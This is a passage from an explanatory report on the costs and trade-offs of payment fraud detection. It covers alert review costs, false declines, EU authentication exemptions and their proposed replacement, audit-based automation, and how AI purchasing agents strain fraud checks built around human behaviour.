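At $3 a case, investigating all 10,890 alerts costs about $33,000. That is about $36 for each fraud caught, or 3.3 cents for each of the million payments. Those 3.3 cents are negligible on a $50 purchase but more than three times the value of a one-cent purchase.

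The table repeats the sum with the European fraud rates:

| Frauds per million payments | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are fraud | Review cost per fraud caught | Review cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the example) | 1% | 8% | $36 | 3.3 cents |
| 680 (remote card payments) | 1% | 6% | $52 | 3.2 cents |
| 150 (all card payments) | 1% | 1% | $225 | 3.0 cents |
| 150 (all card payments) | 0.1% | 12% | $25 | 0.3 cents |

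The average fraudulent card payment in Europe was about €76. Investigating every alert would therefore be worthwhile for remote payments, but for card payments as a whole it would be far too expensive unless the software raised fewer false alarms. The European rates count only the frauds that got past existing defences. Attempted frauds are more common, so the alerts investigators see probably include a larger share of real frauds than the table suggests.

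A company can also respond to an alert without involving an investigator. Suppose a shop earns $10 on each $50 sale and loses $40 of goods in each fraud. Asking the customer for authentication costs 5 cents, stops 90% of the frauds and makes 5% of honest customers abandon the purchase. The table shows what each response to the 10,890 alerts would cost, including fraud losses and lost sales. The last column assumes one-cent payments with the same proportions of profit and loss.

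| Response to every alert | Cost with $50 payments | Cost with one-cent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the payment | $36,000 | $7 |
| Block the payment | $99,900 | $20 |
| Have a person investigate | $32,670 | $32,670 |
| Ask for authentication | $9,140 | $546 |

For $50 payments, authentication is by far the best response. Investigation is only slightly better than doing nothing, and blocking is the worst choice because it turns away many honest customers. For one-cent payments, the shop should approve every payment.

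The exception is a tiny payment that leads to a larger loss. EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters test card numbers in bulk, and a thief can use a small purchase to find out which stolen cards work. An agent that buys a one-cent file should likewise give more weight to the harm the file could do to its computer than to the price.

AI may make investigation cheaper. *FAA Framework* (2025) proposes a system based on a language model that would do most of a card-fraud investigation, partly because human analysts get so many alerts that they tire of them. If an investigation cost 3 cents instead of $3, the bill for all the alerts would fall to $327, or 36 cents per fraud caught. That would easily be worthwhile for $50 payments, but if the payments were one cent each, the $327 bill would still be far more than the $7 that the frauds would cost.

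### Good customers turned away

Payment companies call a wrongly refused payment a false decline. It costs the shop a sale, and the customer may stop using the card. False declines are harder to count than fraudulent payments, because a customer who shops elsewhere leaves no record that the payment was genuine.

*Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* reports that banks accepted about 96% of card payments in physical shops but only 84% online. This gap of 12 percentage points is far larger than the fraud rate, which is well under 1%. Some of the extra refusals stopped real frauds and others may have had nothing to do with fraud, so the gap doesn't measure false declines. But unless attempted fraud is far more common than successful fraud, many of the refused customers were probably honest.

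Between 2016 and 2018, Microsoft reduced its own wrongful rejections by 1.38 percentage points of the value of purchases. It also reduced its fraud losses by 0.52%, which it valued at $75 million. If both percentages are shares of the same sales, Microsoft also stopped rejecting about $200 million of good orders. The two dollar amounts aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft earns only the profit margin on a recovered sale. The study was written by people who worked on the fraud detection system, which Microsoft went on to sell, and the figures cover only part of the company's business.

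False declines should matter less for most work that agents buy. An agent whose one-cent order is declined can try another seller within a second, and the refusal won't offend it as it might a human customer. False declines matter more to the seller, which may have no way to find out why a marketplace's software keeps refusing its customers.

### How European law decides who can skip a check

Most companies choose their own balance between fraud and inconvenience, although European law sets part of it for banks and other payment providers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires strong authentication for electronic payments but lets providers skip it in certain cases.

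One exemption lets a provider skip authentication for small payments. Remote payments of up to €30 qualify until the payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or five in number. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row. One check therefore covers a run of small payments instead of a single one. If a check costs 5 cents and covers €100 of purchases, it adds only 0.05% to their cost, however small each purchase is.

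Another exemption depends on the provider's record. If its software judges a remote payment to be low-risk, the provider can skip authentication up to a limit that rises as its overall fraud rate falls. Multiplying each limit by the highest fraud rate allowed gives a rough figure for the average loss that the law tolerates on the largest exempt payment:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Average loss, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Average loss, credit transfers |
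|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

The tolerated loss stays within a few cents even though the payments differ by hundreds of euros. The break-even rule would give roughly this result if authenticating a card payment cost 5 to 15 cents in trouble and lost sales, although the lawmakers may not have reasoned this way.

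Auditors check providers' fraud figures every year, and a provider whose fraud rate is above the limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption until it has met the limit again for a quarter. A market for agents could copy this by letting sellers with low measured error rates skip some checks until their work gets worse.

A provider that skips authentication is also liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it bears the loss its decision causes. This doesn't hold for all fraud. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024 but about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155. If a bank bears 15% of that, preventing the fraud saves it about €320, so it has much less reason to pay for checks than its customers would like.

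Within the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. Providers choose which payments to exempt, so the difference may not reflect the effect of authentication alone. If they exempt the safer payments, the comparison understates how much authentication helps. Among credit transfers, the authenticated ones had more fraud, probably because banks ask for authentication when a transfer looks risky.

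Fraud rates differed widely between the exemptions. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up about 0.11% of the value of exempt low-value remote payments, but almost none of the value of exempt contactless payments. A thief needs the physical card or phone to pay in a shop, but only the card's details to pay on a website. A low-value transaction is therefore safe enough to leave unchecked only if the fraud would also be hard to repeat thousands of times.

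The EU is now replacing these rules. The payments specialist Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the member states adopted their position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to vote on it, so it was not yet law. The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the compromise text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions for low-risk and low-value payments. *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (Sartor and Orban, 2026) states that the detailed exemption criteria are due 12 months after the regulation takes effect. The limits in the table could therefore still change.

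In April, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expected the new rules to apply in the first half of 2028. Most of them don't apply until 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so the regulation would have had to be in force by September 2026 to meet that date. The second half of 2028 now looks like the earliest they could apply.

### What fraud teams learn from complaints

Banks learn much of what they know about missed fraud from their customers. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank learns of a fraud that its software let through, and can calculate its detection rate and improve how the software scores payments. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. The bank learns of fraud in the other payments only if customers report it, perhaps days later, and some customers may miss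 it because they rarely read their statements.

*Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) found in a survey of victims that people discovered fraud sooner through notifications than by reading statements. A person whose agent makes three purchases a day could use such notifications too, but nobody would read them all if the agent made 3,000.

Buyers of agents' work often get no complaints about errors. If the clinic's Spanish paragraph gives the wrong dose, a patient who takes that dose may never connect the illness with the leaflet. Money laundering is a closer comparison than card fraud, because the customer is often part of the scheme and has no reason to report it. A bank can count how many of its money-laundering alerts lead to a confirmed case, but that count doesn't measure how many cases it missed.

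The checks also distort the data that companies use to improve them. At Microsoft, a payment counts as fraud in the training data if a reviewer rejected it or the bank later reversed it. A reviewer who wrongly rejects an honest customer therefore trains the software to distrust similar customers. A company that blocks nearly every fraud, meanwhile, has few confirmed frauds for training the next version.

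Random audits can correct this bias, but they use the same reviewers that automation is meant to relieve. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies how a company can decide which payments to leave to software. He first proves that past results alone can't settle the question. The payments that the software has just approved, and whose outcomes aren't known yet, could all be good or all be fraudulent, and the data so far would look the same. The company therefore has to assume something about how quickly the risk can change.

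Deng's method makes this assumption explicit. For each range of risk scores, the company audits random payments and calculates the highest error rate consistent with the results. It then adds an allowance for the age of the results and automates the decision only if the total is within its limit.

For example, suppose the limit is 0.5%, the audits rule out an error rate above 0.3%, and the company assumes the rate can rise by up to 0.01 percentage points a day. If the audit results are 10 days old on average, the total is 0.4% and the software can decide. If they are 30 days old on average, the total is 0.6% and the payments go back to human reviewers, even though the audits found nothing wrong.

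Deng tested the method with simulated audits on two sets of payment records and one of Bitcoin transactions, which researchers use to develop software against money laundering:

| Data | Share of decisions automated | Share of cases people still review |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 84% | 24% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 67% | 46% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 81% | 43% |

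The shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated decisions. Judging from these figures, they audited about 10% of the automated decisions in the first data set, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. In the Bitcoin data, auditing the software took more work than deciding the remaining cases by hand. With too few audits, a company waits a long time before it can automate anything, and with too many, the audits use up the time that automation saves. These results also assume that the risk doesn't change over time, which is the most favourable case.

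A buyer of agents' work faces the same choice with even less information. If it takes a year to learn whether a result is right, audit evidence will usually be too old to justify trusting the seller.

### When cheats change their methods

Fraudsters watch what gets through and adjust. Microsoft found that software trained on a year of data reacted too slowly to new tricks, because the old cases outnumbered the few weeks of new ones. It also found that software trained only on recent data could no longer detect the old tricks. It therefore combined two models. One learns from at least a year of confirmed results, and the other corrects the first one's score using recent data, some of it unconfirmed.

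Linking accounts also helped. One fraudster used 753 accounts and 591 cards or other payment methods, and cost Microsoft $60,000. The company connected the purchases through shared details such as devices and email addresses, and then prevented another $300,000 of losses. Many of these purchases would have looked normal if judged one at a time. The study of x402 payments similarly grouped wallets by their source of funds.

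Fraudsters can also get past a check by deceiving the person who can pass it. In 2024, payments that criminals tricked people into making accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe, up from 65% a year earlier. The victims could authenticate these payments because they were the real account holders. A fraudster could likewise trick an agent with a valid credential into buying something useless.

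### When the customer is a program

Many fraud checks rely on how people normally behave. The European rules require providers to look for unusual spending, unfamiliar devices or software, and abnormal locations before they exempt a payment as low-risk. An honest agent could trigger all of these checks if it runs in a distant data centre, shops at four in the morning and makes more purchases in an hour than its owner makes in a month. Some online shops also use puzzles designed to tell people from computers, and an honest agent should fail these.

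A small number of agents could overwhelm the investigators. If agents made 2% of the million payments in the earlier example, and the software flagged half of those instead of 1%, there would be 9,800 more false alarms. The cost of investigation would rise from $36 to $69 per fraud caught, even though the amount of fraud hadn't changed. If the company raised its threshold to remove the extra alerts, it would miss more fraud committed by people. A thief's agent could also study a victim's past purchases and imitate them more patiently than a human thief would.

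If merchants can recognise agents through signed requests, they can compare an agent's behaviour with that of other agents instead of that of people. But fraud detection software still needs examples to learn from. Agents are new and their operators keep changing the models behind them, so a year of history may describe agents that no longer exist.

Strong authentication is also a problem for agents because it normally needs a person with a password, phone or fingerprint. Under the low-value exemption, an agent paying one cent at a time could make about 10,000 payments before reaching the €100 total limit. If its bank limits the number of payments instead, the agent would have to ask its owner to authenticate after about five. For an agent that buys small pieces of work, the choice between these two limits matters far more than the €30 limit on each payment.

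The rules allow a customer to authenticate a batch of payments at once. One approval could cover 1,000 purchases, but only for a stated total and named recipients. This suits a clinic that orders 1,000 paragraphs from translation agents it already knows, but not an agent that chooses its sellers as it goes, because its owner can't name them in advance.
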